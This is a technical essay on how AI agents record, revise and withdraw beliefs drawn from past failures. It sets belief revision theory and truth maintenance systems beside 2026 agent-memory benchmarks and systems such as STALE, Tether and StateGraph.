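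Across eight test sets, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and links. The links added about 17% to the cost of a task compared with the lessons alone.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often an agent failed tasks that it had usually solved without memory. The figure was 6.5% with the lessons alone, 4.5% with links, and 9.7% when they ran the agent again without memory, so a failure after reading a lesson is often due to chance. A judge model examined 355 failures by agents with various memory systems, all on tasks the agents had solved three times out of three without memory. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 20% of the cases, the item itself was wrong.

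On two of the benchmarks, agents given only lessons from failed runs did better than agents given only lessons from successful runs. But with only failure lessons, agents also failed 9.3% and 9.4% of the tasks they had usually solved before. Links reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

In one Minecraft crafting task, links from lessons to logs prevented over-avoidance. A lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent that had only the lessons avoided the procedure and failed. The agent that also had the links opened the logs, saw that the procedure had worked in a successful run, and completed the task.

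Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to be careful rather than from the logs. In the text-based benchmarks, runs where the agent never opened a log still scored higher than runs with the lessons alone, and the agent reported using fewer lessons. It opened a log in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

### Why the results differ, and what to record

With the full history, Opus 5.5 gained about 22 points over plain retries on the robot tasks. GPT-5.4-mini gained 9 points on the Python bugs, though that estimate is uncertain, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained nothing in Bolt Unscrew. Much of this variation probably depends on how hard it is to rediscover what the record contains. A robot can learn about a hidden weight only by moving the object, so an agent without memory has to repeat the mistake. In Ye and colleagues' study, every attempt, including the plain retries, began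 with the output of the failing test, and most of the reference fixes changed a single file, so the transcript had much less to add.

The agent must also be able to interpret the record and act on it. GPT-5.6-Sol had evidence that the holes were full but read it as a series of missed clicks. On the robot tasks, the two strongest models gained 25 and 22 points from their history, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 11. Greater ability may also make a model more responsive to a bad record. The 14B model did more damage than the 7B model after reading an outdated trace, although the difference was not significant after correction.

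Studies without a plain-retry control overstate how much memory helps. Opus 5.5 solved 44% of the resettable robot scenes on its first attempt and 79% within three attempts when it kept its history. Plain retries would have brought it to 58%, so memory accounts for only about 60% of the improvement.

These results favour keeping the transcript in storage and showing the agent a short, factual note that links to it. Xie and colleagues tried something similar, instructing GPT-6.1-Sol to write a brief factual note after a failure and then change at least one decisive choice, not just the speed or a small offset. They also told it to run low-effort physical tests and repeatedly check completed steps. Success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and token use fell by about 30%, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the note from that of the other instructions.

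A useful note from a coding agent might read: "Attempt 2, code version 4f1c. Changed the leap-year check in the date module. The February test still failed: expected 29, got 28. Full log: run 118. Untested guess: a second function also counts the days." The version number lets the harness detect that the code has changed and rerun the test. The expected and actual values give the next agent evidence to reason from, and the run number lets it look up anything the note left out. The guess is marked "untested" because the agent's diagnosis is the part most likely to be wrong. If a later attempt disproves the guess, the harness should add that result as a new entry and leave the original observation unchanged.

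## Was the agent wrong, or has the world changed?

Suppose the agent from the install example tries again at 10:40 and this time gets the plotting library. It has to change its note, "no network access here", and decide whether the note was true at 10:02 and has since gone stale, or was wrong from the start. *Belief revision theory*, the branch of logic that studies how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives, treats these two cases differently.

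### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

The dominant version of the theory is the *AGM model*, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of earlier work by two of them on changes in legal codes. The model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from it. No real agent works out all the consequences of its beliefs, but the assumption simplifies the logic.

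An agent can change K in three ways.

| Operation | What the agent does | In the install example |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, K + p | Adds p and removes nothing | Learns the library's version number |
| Contraction, K ÷ p | Removes p, and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows | Stops believing that the sandbox blocks the network |
| Revision, K * p | Adds p and removes whatever contradicts it | Comes to believe that the network works |

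The *Levi identity*, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". To accept that the network works, the agent first stops believing that it doesn't and then adds the new belief. If it skipped the first step, it would hold contradictory beliefs, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

After the first step alone, the agent believes neither that the network works nor that it doesn't. When a failure record is doubtful, the agent should often stop there. Suppose it notices at 10:05 that it had mistyped the package server's address. The request would have failed with or without a block, so the timeout isn't evidence for or against one. The agent should therefore replace its diagnosis with "cause unknown". Writing "the network works" would replace one unsupported diagnosis with another.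 Deleting the whole note would also remove the diagnosis, but then a later session wouldn't know that anyone had tried.

### Which belief should go?

The AGM model consists largely of *postulates*, rules that every acceptable operation must satisfy. They are based on the idea of *minimal change*, which means that the agent should alter its beliefs as little as the new information allows (Aravanis, 2025, *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*). If the information contradicts nothing in K, the agent adds it. If there is a contradiction, the agent usually has a choice about which beliefs to give up. For example, before 10:40 the agent believed that there was no network access and that installing a package needs network access, which together imply that the install will fail. When the install succeeds, the agent must give up at least one of these two beliefs, and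 logic doesn't determine which.

The successful install may not be enough reason for the agent to drop its belief about the network. Many installers keep copies of packages on disk. If this one used a saved copy, the install didn't need the network and the block could still be there.

Gärdenfors proposed that the agent rank its beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which reflects how useful each belief is in inquiry, and give up the least entrenched first. An agent forced to choose would normally keep a law of nature and give up a single factual claim. This is risky for failure records. "No network access here" resembles a law because it would explain every failed download in the session, but it rests on one timeout. An agent would do better to rank its beliefs by the evidence for them.

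One formal condition on entrenchment is more helpful: a belief can't be more entrenched than anything it implies. "The sandbox blocks all packages" implies "the sandbox blocks the plotting library", so the agent has to be at least as ready to give up the general claim as the specific one. Avoidance rules are usually general claims of this kind.

The theory doesn't supply the rest of the ranking. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that it offers limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts, and that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The intractability should rarely matter for a short notes file. For a failure record, a reasonable order puts the logged command and output at the top, the diagnosis well below them and the avoidance rule at the bottom. In the example, the output may settle the question if the installer printed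 whether it downloaded the package or used a saved copy.

Minimal change can also preserve too much. Under the AGM postulate of *recovery*, an agent that removes a belief and later adds it back regains every belief it lost in the removal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who believes that George is a mass murderer, then stops believing that George is a criminal, and later learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery requires this person to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

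The same thing could happen to a discarded diagnosis. Suppose the agent stops believing that the sandbox contains any lasting barrier, and so also stops believing that the network is blocked. It then finds that one folder is read-only, which is a lasting barrier. Under recovery, its belief that the network is blocked comes back, because K contained "if there is any lasting barrier, the network is blocked". This sentence follows logically from the original diagnosis, and the agent kept it when it withdrew the diagnosis.

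Logicians can avoid this by using a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently, not those that merely follow from them. A notes file is already much like a belief base. Nobody would write that conditional sentence in a notes file, so a diagnosis the agent has deleted won't return this way.

### Revision and update

The AGM postulates suit new information about a world that stays the same. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that a changing world needs different rules. They used *revision* for taking in new information about a static world and *update* for changing beliefs to match a change in the world, including one that a robot itself has made.

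The table applies this to the install. In both later cases, the agent downloads the library at 10:40. In one, the user had lifted a block at 10:30. In the other, the agent had read its log and corrected a mistyped address.

| Belief | After the timeout | User lifted a block (update) | Agent corrected an address (revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request timed out at 10:02 | Held | Held | Held |
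| The sandbox blocked the network at 10:02 | Held | Held | Withdrawn |
| The sandbox blocks the network now | Held | Rejected | Rejected |

The middle row affects what the agent should do next. If the block was real, whatever the agent inferred from it before 10:30 is still valid, and the user might restore the block. If the address was wrong, the agent should reconsider every other failure it blamed on the block and look for the same typing error elsewhere.

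The two operations can also lead to different conclusions from almost the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an agent that knows there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. The agent can conclude that there is no magazine if someone says there is a book on the table, but not if someone says that a book has since been put there.

An agent could make this mistake with an outage notice. Suppose it knows that at 10:02 either the package server was down or the sandbox was blocking the network, but not both. A notice that the server was down at 10:02 would rule out the block, whereas a notice that it went down at 10:30 would give no evidence about the block. An agent that shortens either notice to "the server is down" loses this difference.

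Katsuno and Mendelzon's remedy was to attach a time to each belief. The agent can then keep both "the network was blocked at 10:02" and "the network was open at 10:40", because they don't contradict each other. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern explain that revision works in a changing world as long as the truth of each statement stays fixed. "The network is blocked" can become false by the afternoon, but whether the network was blocked at 10:02 never changes. They also show that once every statement includes a time, update comes very close to satisfying the AGM rules for revision, except that the agent may be unable to rank all the possibilities in a single order.

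The agent can't tell from dates whether its belief about 10:02 was true. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner that believed a bird's wing was broken and now has to give up that belief. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken, and new evidence about the wing can't in general show which.

Friedman and Halpern show that revision assumes the facts haven't changed, while update explains each surprise by a change that happened as recently as possible. An agent that always updated would conclude that the block ended just before 10:40, and it would never find out that it misdiagnoses timeouts. An agent that always revised would treat every success as proof of an earlier mistake, and it might stop trusting notes about real blocks.

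So the agent needs evidence about whether something changed. It could check when someone last edited the sandbox settings, or ask the user. Changes the agent made itself are the easiest to confirm, because they appear in its transcript. Without such evidence, the agent should keep both explanations open and weigh them with Bayes' rule.

### When the new report is wrong

Under the *success* postulate, revising by p always produces a set of beliefs that contains p, so the agent has to accept every new report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this postulate the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision, and it suits error messages poorly. Suppose that at 10:50 another tool prints "no internet connection" when only that tool's server is down. An agent that followed the postulate would conclude that it had lost its connection.

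In *non-prioritised* revision, the agent can reject a new report. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes this as giving up success (the requirement to accept all new information) to preserve consistency. The main versions would handle the message as follows:

| Method | How the agent treats "no internet connection" |
|---|---|
| Semi-revision | Accepts it only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts |
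| Screened revision | Rejects it if it contradicts a protected core of beliefs |
| Credibility-limited revision | Accepts it only if it belongs to a set of credible statements |
| Selective revision | May accept part of it, such as "either the connection or that tool's server is down" |

Selective revision seems the most useful of these for an agent, because an error message is often partly right. A simpler solution is to record what the tool printed, as in "At 10:50 the tool printed 'no internet connection'." The agent can safely accept that sentence, since the harness has the exact text, and decide separately whether the tool was right.

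Refusing reports is also dangerous. If "no network access here" were part of the protected core, the agent would reject a report that an install had worked. This over-avoidance would be especially hard to correct, because the agent would disregard any evidence against the note.

Repeated evidence might not help either. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) describes the rule of *relative success*, under which the agent either accepts a new belief or keeps its old ones. Unless something else about the agent changes, a rejected report has no effect on it, so the agent can reject the tenth report of a working network as easily as the first. *Improvement* operators, a later extension of the theory, avoid this. Each report makes a claim more plausible even if the agent doesn't believe it yet, so a later report can convince the agent. An agent could get a similar effect by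 counting the reports it has rejected.

### What the theory leaves out

In the classical AGM theory, an agent can only believe that there is a lasting barrier, disbelieve it or do neither, so it can't represent how the timing of a second failure changes the likelihood of a barrier. Entrenchment ranks beliefs but doesn't measure how likely they are. Probabilities do, but under Bayes' rule a belief with a probability of 1 can never become less certain, so an agent shouldn't give any diagnosis a probability of 1.

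The original postulates also offer little guidance on a series of changes, as Aravanis notes. The best-known extension, by Darwiche and Pearl, includes this rule for a report q that contradicts an earlier report p:

(K * p) * q = K * q

Suppose an agent can believe only that a service works or that it doesn't. If it watches the service go up and down all day and finally sees it fail, it ends up with the same belief as an agent that saw only the last failure. Neither believes that the service is unreliable. Liao and colleagues described the same problem in agent memories that overwrite a note after every result. Timestamps solve it, because "worked at 10:40" and "failed at 10:50" are compatible, and together they show that the service is unreliable.

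Friedman and Halpern point out another simplification, which is that revision and update both treat an observation as evidence only for the fact observed. In their example, a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston also learns something about Nepal, perhaps that cable television is available there. Similarly, an agent that reads on a public status page that the package server is down also learns that it can reach the web, which is strong evidence against "no network access here".

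Finally, the theory applies only once new information has arrived. It doesn't account for the time or money an agent spends getting that information, so it can't help the agent decide whether to check an old note.

### Do language models notice that a memory is out of date?

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give up a memory when later evidence undermines it without openly contradicting it. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never says the cycling has stopped, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer this.

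The benchmark has 400 such cases in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. Each case comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes it does, and one is an ordinary request that the model can answer well only by using the new fact. The table averages the two kinds of case.

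| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best of the models without added memory software. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but it seldom objected when a question assumed that the fact was still true. A coding agent with the same weakness might download and install a package at 10:40, which shows that the network is working, and then comply without objection when a user writes "since we have no network, draw the chart without the library".

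But some of the questions that take the old fact for granted are debatable. One asks for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day, although the user has since broken a leg. The bike still needs maintenance, so a model that writes the plan hasn't made much of a mistake. Some of the changes are uncertain too. In one case, a user who lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved. The user might be on holiday, so withdrawing the belief about Portland seems more reasonable than replacing it.

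LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions. Even when it did, more than half of its answers were wrong. When the new evidence first arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory alongside it but marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing a change.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision as soon as new evidence arrives. A model looks for old memories that the evidence might affect and labels each one keep, stale, replace or unknown. The "unknown" label is close to contraction because it stops the system from relying on an old belief when there is nothing to replace it. The prototype helped most with questions that assumed the old fact. On ordinary requests it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was running on a much weaker model.

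None of the four labels records whether an old memory was wrong from the start. This doesn't matter for *STALE*, because its cases are about users whose circumstances change. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can update outdated memories, and a model could do well on it without being able to recognise its own misdiagnoses.

### Do models drop conclusions that still have support?

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, studied a case closer to contraction. They told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. After the model chooses B, the researchers withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In matching cases, another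 candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

All ten models were right almost every time before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues ran similar tests with adapted versions of three benchmarks, one on tracking changing situations (bAbI) and two on logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). They also let the models write a short explanation before the second answer.

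| Task | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with explanation | Should change, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models were better at changing an answer than at keeping one. The explanations suggest one reason. After a candidate lost its priority, some models left it out and compared only the other two. They treated the loss of a reason for choosing the candidate as a reason against it. This confuses contraction with revision, a mistake the Levi identity helps to avoid.

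The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and their results varied a lot. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B chose the right candidate 17% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91%. Larger models that reason at length may do much better. The logical tasks were also hard for these models before any withdrawal, with accuracy of 63% on FOLIO and 53% on ProofWriter.

Telling models to look at the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should stay the same. Training on the same kind of task raised it by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But when Park and colleagues trained models only on choosing candidates, the gain on the other three tasks was only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned each task's pattern more than a general skill.

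The models in *STALE* mostly held on to beliefs for too long, while those tested by Park and colleagues often gave them up too soon. This may be because Park and colleagues announced the withdrawal in the latest message, whereas *STALE* implied the change somewhere in a long history. In both studies, the models seem to have responded more to what the text stated outright than to what followed from it.

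A coding agent could make the same mistake with a failure record. Suppose it has two reasons to believe that the sandbox blocks the network: the timeout at 10:02 and a line in the sandbox settings that forbids outgoing traffic. If it then finds that it had mistyped the server's address, the timeout is no longer evidence of a block. The agent should still believe in the block because of the settings, but it can do so only if it still knows that they were one of its reasons.

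## How can a conclusion be withdrawn when its reason is gone?

An agent can work out which conclusions still hold after a reason is lost only if it has stored its reasons. *Truth maintenance systems*, a family of programs from the 1970s and 1980s, store beliefs together with the reasons for them. Jon Doyle published an influential one in 1979, six years before the AGM paper. Almeida and Casals argue that these early programs may still be useful to agent builders, because the programs' designers cared about running time and about handling changes one at a time.

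### Beliefs with their reasons attached

In a program of this kind, a problem solver draws conclusions and the truth maintenance system records what each conclusion rests on. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) sketches how Doyle's version works. Each belief is labelled *in* if the program currently holds it and *out* if it doesn't. It also has one or more *justifications*, each with an in-list and an out-list. A justification is valid when everything on its in-list is in and everything on its out-list is out. A belief is in as long as it has at least one valid justification. The out-list allows reasoning by default, as in "conclude that the network is blocked unless something else explains the timeout".

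Suppose that after the failed install, the agent decides to write a small plotting library by hand. It later reads its log and finds that it had mistyped the package server's address.

| Belief | Justification | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The install timed out at 10:02 | The log | In | In |
| Something else explains the timeout | The typing error in the log | Out | In |
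| The sandbox blocks the network | The timeout, unless something else explains it | In | Out |
| Do not install packages | The block | In | Out |
| Write a replacement library by hand | The need for a chart, and the ban on installing | In | Out |
| Use the saved copy of the Python manual | Either the block, or the fact that the copy matches the Python version in use | In | In |
| The project contains a hand-written plotting library | The files on disk | In | In |

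The system starts from the change and rechecks the beliefs that depend on it. The typing error explains the timeout, so the justification for believing in the block is no longer valid. That belief has no other justification, so the system labels it out. The ban on installing depended only on the block, and the plan to write a library depended on the ban, so both are labelled out too. The saved manual stays in because the agent has another reason to use it. Similarly, the block would have stayed in if a line in the sandbox settings had forbidden outgoing traffic. Relabelling a belief as out is a contraction, so the agent stops believing that the network is blocked without concluding that it is open.

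The belief that the hand-written library exists stays in because its justification is the file on disk, not the plan that led to it. Truth maintenance can withdraw a plan, but it can't undo an action. Replacing the library now would be a new decision, which depends on how well the code works and how many other files already use it. A harness could link each action to the beliefs behind it, then list the resulting files, messages and payments when one of those beliefs goes out.

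Doyle's system also rejects circular support, which can easily arise in a memory file. Suppose an agent writes "do not install packages" because of "no network access here". In a later session, it loads only the ban and writes "no network access here" to explain it. Each note then supports the other, and both would stay in the file even if the timeout were withdrawn as a reason. To prevent this, the system has to trace every chain of reasons back to something outside the loop, such as a logged observation.

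### Recording the combination that failed

When Doyle's system finds a contradiction, it traces the contradiction's justifications back to the underlying assumptions, picks one as the cause and withdraws it. The agent did much the same when it wrote "no network access here".

De Kleer's system keeps the whole set. Before the install, the agent in effect assumed that the server was up, that the sandbox let traffic out, that the address was correct and that the time limit was long enough. If all four had been true at 10:02, the install would have worked, so the failure shows that they can't all have been true. The system stores such a set of conflicting assumptions as a *nogood*:

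{server up, sandbox open, address correct, time limit long enough}

At least one member of the nogood is false, but it could be any of them. If a public status page then confirms that the server was up, the other three form a smaller nogood, which replaces the larger one. If the agent also rules out the address and the time limit, only "sandbox open" is left, and the diagnosis now has support. This works only if the list is complete. If nobody listed the proxy setting as an assumption, the agent will blame the sandbox for a proxy fault.

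De Kleer had earlier used similar reasoning in a program that finds faults in electronic circuits. The program makes a separate assumption for each component that it works. When a measurement contradicts the program's prediction, a group of components becomes suspect, and the best next measurement is the one that reveals most about those the program hasn't yet verified.

A nogood also rules out less than an avoidance rule. Suppose a build fails with version 2 of a library on Python 3.8. The nogood {library version 2, Python 3.8} leaves the agent free to use either one without the other, while "version 2 doesn't work" would rule out combinations nobody has tried. De Kleer criticises earlier systems for similarly ruling out too much. When two assumptions conflicted, those systems worked with only one at a time, although the conflict casts doubt only on conclusions that need both.

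Nogoods also save work. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three two-way choices, where testing every combination takes 24 demanding calculations. Undoing the most recent choice after each contradiction reduces that to 14. Eight of those 14 can still be avoided, mostly by recording what each result and contradiction depended on. Similarly, if a coding agent's build breaks after five edits and the second edit caused the failure, undoing the fifth won't fix it.

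De Kleer's system labels each of its other beliefs with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. The plan to use the saved manual would have two such sets, {a block caused the timeout} and {the saved copy matches the Python version}. When an assumption is withdrawn, the system keeps the plan if it still accepts every assumption in at least one set. An agent that doesn't know why the install failed can therefore reason under both explanations at once and act on whatever follows from either. Doyle's system can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

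The drawback is that *n* assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer says the method suits tasks that call for many solutions and needs extra work to find just one. A coding agent usually needs only one workable plan, so in-and-out labels will often be enough, as long as the agent stores the whole nogood instead of just the one assumption it blames.

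De Kleer's system never removes a nogood once it has found one. For an agent, that is safe if the nogood contains a dated assumption such as "the server was up at 10:02", but an undated one such as "the server is up" would turn the nogood into a permanent ban.

### Who supplies the links in agent memory?

In the older systems, the problem solver reported a justification each time it applied a rule, but a language model that writes "no network access here" reports none. Several 2026 systems apply truth maintenance to agent memory, and they differ mainly in where they get the links between beliefs. Three of them (PACMI, Tether and StateGraph) have the same first author, Yiqi Wang, so their results are less independent than those of three unrelated papers would be.

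Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, wanted to study what a memory can do once the links exist, so they took the links from the human-annotated labels of their own benchmark. In their example, an agent learns that a hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the memory that this replaces as superseded, the claim resting on that memory as needing verification, and the decision based on the claim as historical only. Memories that don't depend on the old one stay active, even if they are about similar things.

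PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Following the links accounted for little of that advantage. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually received the new evidence anyway. Removing a separate check for questions based on an outdated fact had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 99% to 83%.

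Links should matter more when the agent can't see the evidence that undermines its belief. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. A user pastes a build log showing that a library uses a model file signed with a certain key. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. When the user then asks to publish the library, the agent's memory search finds only the old verdict that the library passed.

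In the Tether system, the language model that writes the memory links each verdict, as it records it, to the exact versions the verdict rests on. The model supplies these links because the relevant text is usually in its context at that moment. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows the links through the whole store. If anything a passing verdict rests on has failed, the program shows the verdict as "not established", and the agent can run the check again.

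The table covers the 1,364 objects in the main test that would fail a check because something they depend on failed. The last column is an average over all 2,903 objects, including sound ones.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
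| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Any failure withdraws all earlier passes | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Without links, the agent usually saw nothing about the failure behind the outdated pass it relied on, and in those cases it published 645 of 657 objects. When it did see something about the failure, it still published 199 of 318, so putting the evidence in the prompt is not enough. Showing the agent the linked records and letting it reason about them itself was slightly less safe than Tether, at 2.6%, and used 55% more tokens.

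Withdrawing everything after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example of the same trade-off. One project has a finished implementation with probability one half, another has a valid audit receipt with probability one half, and a joint release needs both. Each project counts for a quarter of the possible loss and the release for half. Then a notice invalidates the receipt. An agent that keeps its old plan has an expected loss of 1/4. An agent that forgets everything has an expected loss of 1/8, because half the time it repeats an implementation that was already finished. An agent that withdraws only the receipt and the release that depended on it has no loss.

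Tether withdraws passes but never failures, so it addresses only half of the problem with failure records. If a library fails because of a revoked key and the user then replaces the key, the recorded failure stays until the agent checks again. Failures are harder to withdraw than passes. A pass depends on every part being sound, so one bad part is enough to withdraw it. A failure needs only one bad part, and Tether's checking tool doesn't report which, so the memory can't identify the repair that would remove the cause. In de Kleer's terms, a failed check yields a nogood, a set of assumptions that can't all be true.

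StateGraph can link a belief to its reason after the memory is written. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes these links from clues such as a shared task or the word "because". It then tests each link by checking whether one belief would still hold if the other were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the dependent belief would no longer hold, and weak if it would only become doubtful. StateGraph withdraws a belief only if a strict link fails and no independent support remains. If a weak link fails and nothing else supports the belief, StateGraph marks it as uncertain. It also stops pending actions that have lost a precondition, so a meeting planned for Friday afternoon goes back for replanning if the user mentions a flight at that time.

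StateGraph scored 79.5 out of 100 for withdrawing the right downstream beliefs on 50 cases that Wang and colleagues wrote themselves. Their version of CUPMem, the memory prototype from the *STALE* study, scored 64.3. The gap was 7 points when the affected belief was one step away and 26 points when it was three or more steps away. These are early results, with only 10 to 15 cases at each distance and no significance tests.

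*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an agent that rejoins a team after others have changed the shared work. If the harness has recorded that an item was replaced or cancelled, TRACE removes it directly. Otherwise, a model looks for events that might undermine an item, and another model call examines each suspected pair of event and item. On the cases in *STALE* where one changed fact affects another, TRACE beat the best of five simpler methods by 19 to 28 points with three different models, using about 2.3 times as many tokens. It did not consistently improve results on a benchmark that stated replacements openly.

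### When links are missing or wrong

One objection is that a model will miss some dependencies and invent others. In Tether's main test, the model recorded 99.8% of the dependencies, each of which appeared in the same message as the request to check the object. Wang and colleagues then moved the dependencies to separate sessions.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published |
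|---|---|---|
| With the request to check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Nearly all the harm came from missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the whole chain of links was recorded, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When the researchers added false links equal to 20% of the total, the agent only made more unnecessary checks. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should check everything if even one bad publication is unacceptable.

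An invented link can do more harm in failure records than in Tether, where it leads the agent to doubt a sound library and check it again. If the rule "never run this script on the live database" is falsely linked to a reason that is later withdrawn, an agent could drop the rule and run the script. An agent that withdraws a ban on a dangerous action should therefore mark it "reason unknown, investigate first" rather than treat the action as permitted.

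StateGraph's search for candidates found only 62.5% of the true links. Its score for withdrawals could still be higher, because a wrong link does no harm if it leaves every belief's status unchanged. The counterfactual question helped remove false links. Without it, the rate of wrongful withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 19.0%, and without the search for other support it rose to 21.0%. But the same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so it may repeat the same mistake at each step. Wang and colleagues name this as an open problem.

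A harness can supply some links without guessing. It has the exact command, the output and the version of each file the agent read, but it can't observe which of these the agent's conclusion rested on. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two workarounds with an assistant that stores facts about a person, such as a list of important contacts worked out from a calendar. In one version, the harness marked an item for renewal whenever anything arrived in the source it came from, such as the calendar or inbox. This missed almost no changes, but it also renewed over 99% of the items that hadn't changed. In the other version, the harness watched only the groups of records that the model had cited. That version missed 17% of changed items after ordinary edits to the records, and 32% after the person had redefined terms such as "important".

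Most of the missed changes involved records that the model couldn't have cited because they became relevant only after it had written the item. Failure records have the same gap. An agent that searches three package servers and writes "no server has this library" can cite three failed searches, but the claim also depends on there being no fourth server. If someone adds one, the cited records don't change. Doyle's out-list could hold that condition ("unless there is another server"), but only if the agent thought to write it down.

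### When the agent has to work out a conclusion again

Software build systems routinely use links of this kind. When a source file changes, the build system finds and recompiles the programs that depend on it, and the same source should give the same program. But a language model that rewrites a lesson after its evidence has changed may produce different lessons from the same evidence.

Xu and colleagues separate noticing a change from repairing the item. Let *m* be the share of changed items the memory fails to notice, *r* the share it gets right when it works out a noticed item again, and *a* the share of unnoticed items that are right anyway. The accuracy on changed items is then

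(1 − m)r + ma

A memory that detects every change therefore gains only *r* − *a* over one that detects none. After items such as "important contacts" were redefined, Qwen3.5-9B had an *r* of 6.7% and an *a* of 7.5%, so detecting the change did not help. When the researchers' own code did the recalculation, *r* was 100% and *a* was 62%, so detecting the change added 38 points.

Four small open-weight models each got at most 25% of these items right when they worked them out again, while exact recalculation got at least 91% right. This was partly because the models saw only a selection of the records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50% right from such a selection and 92% when it saw every relevant record, though that took up to 44,000 tokens per item. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7% right even with every record. It did much better when it wrote a short program to calculate the answer, which recovered about 57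 of the 83 points that exact recalculation gained after edits to the records. But the programs often returned values for records that the user had deleted.

Some failure records could use the same remedy. For example, a program can recount how many of the last ten requests to a server timed out. But if one of the attempts behind a lesson such as "the bug is probably in the date module" turns out to be invalid, rewriting the lesson takes judgement that a program lacks, and a weak model may replace one bad lesson with another.

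But an agent can often withdraw a diagnosis without replacing it. Tether shows the verdict as "not established" and lets the agent run a check whose answer is always correct. The agent in the install example can likewise retry the install with the right address. Few diagnoses can be checked perfectly, but a new observation is usually better than a new guess from the old evidence.

### Withdrawing a belief without erasing it

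If a system deletes a belief when its reason fails, it can no longer answer questions about the past. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with PACMI rewrote outdated memories in place. It correctly answered every question about the current state but only 42% of those about earlier states. PACMI, which keeps the original text and changes only its status, correctly answered all the questions about earlier states. TRACE likewise keeps rejected items available for audit but doesn't let the returning agent act on them.

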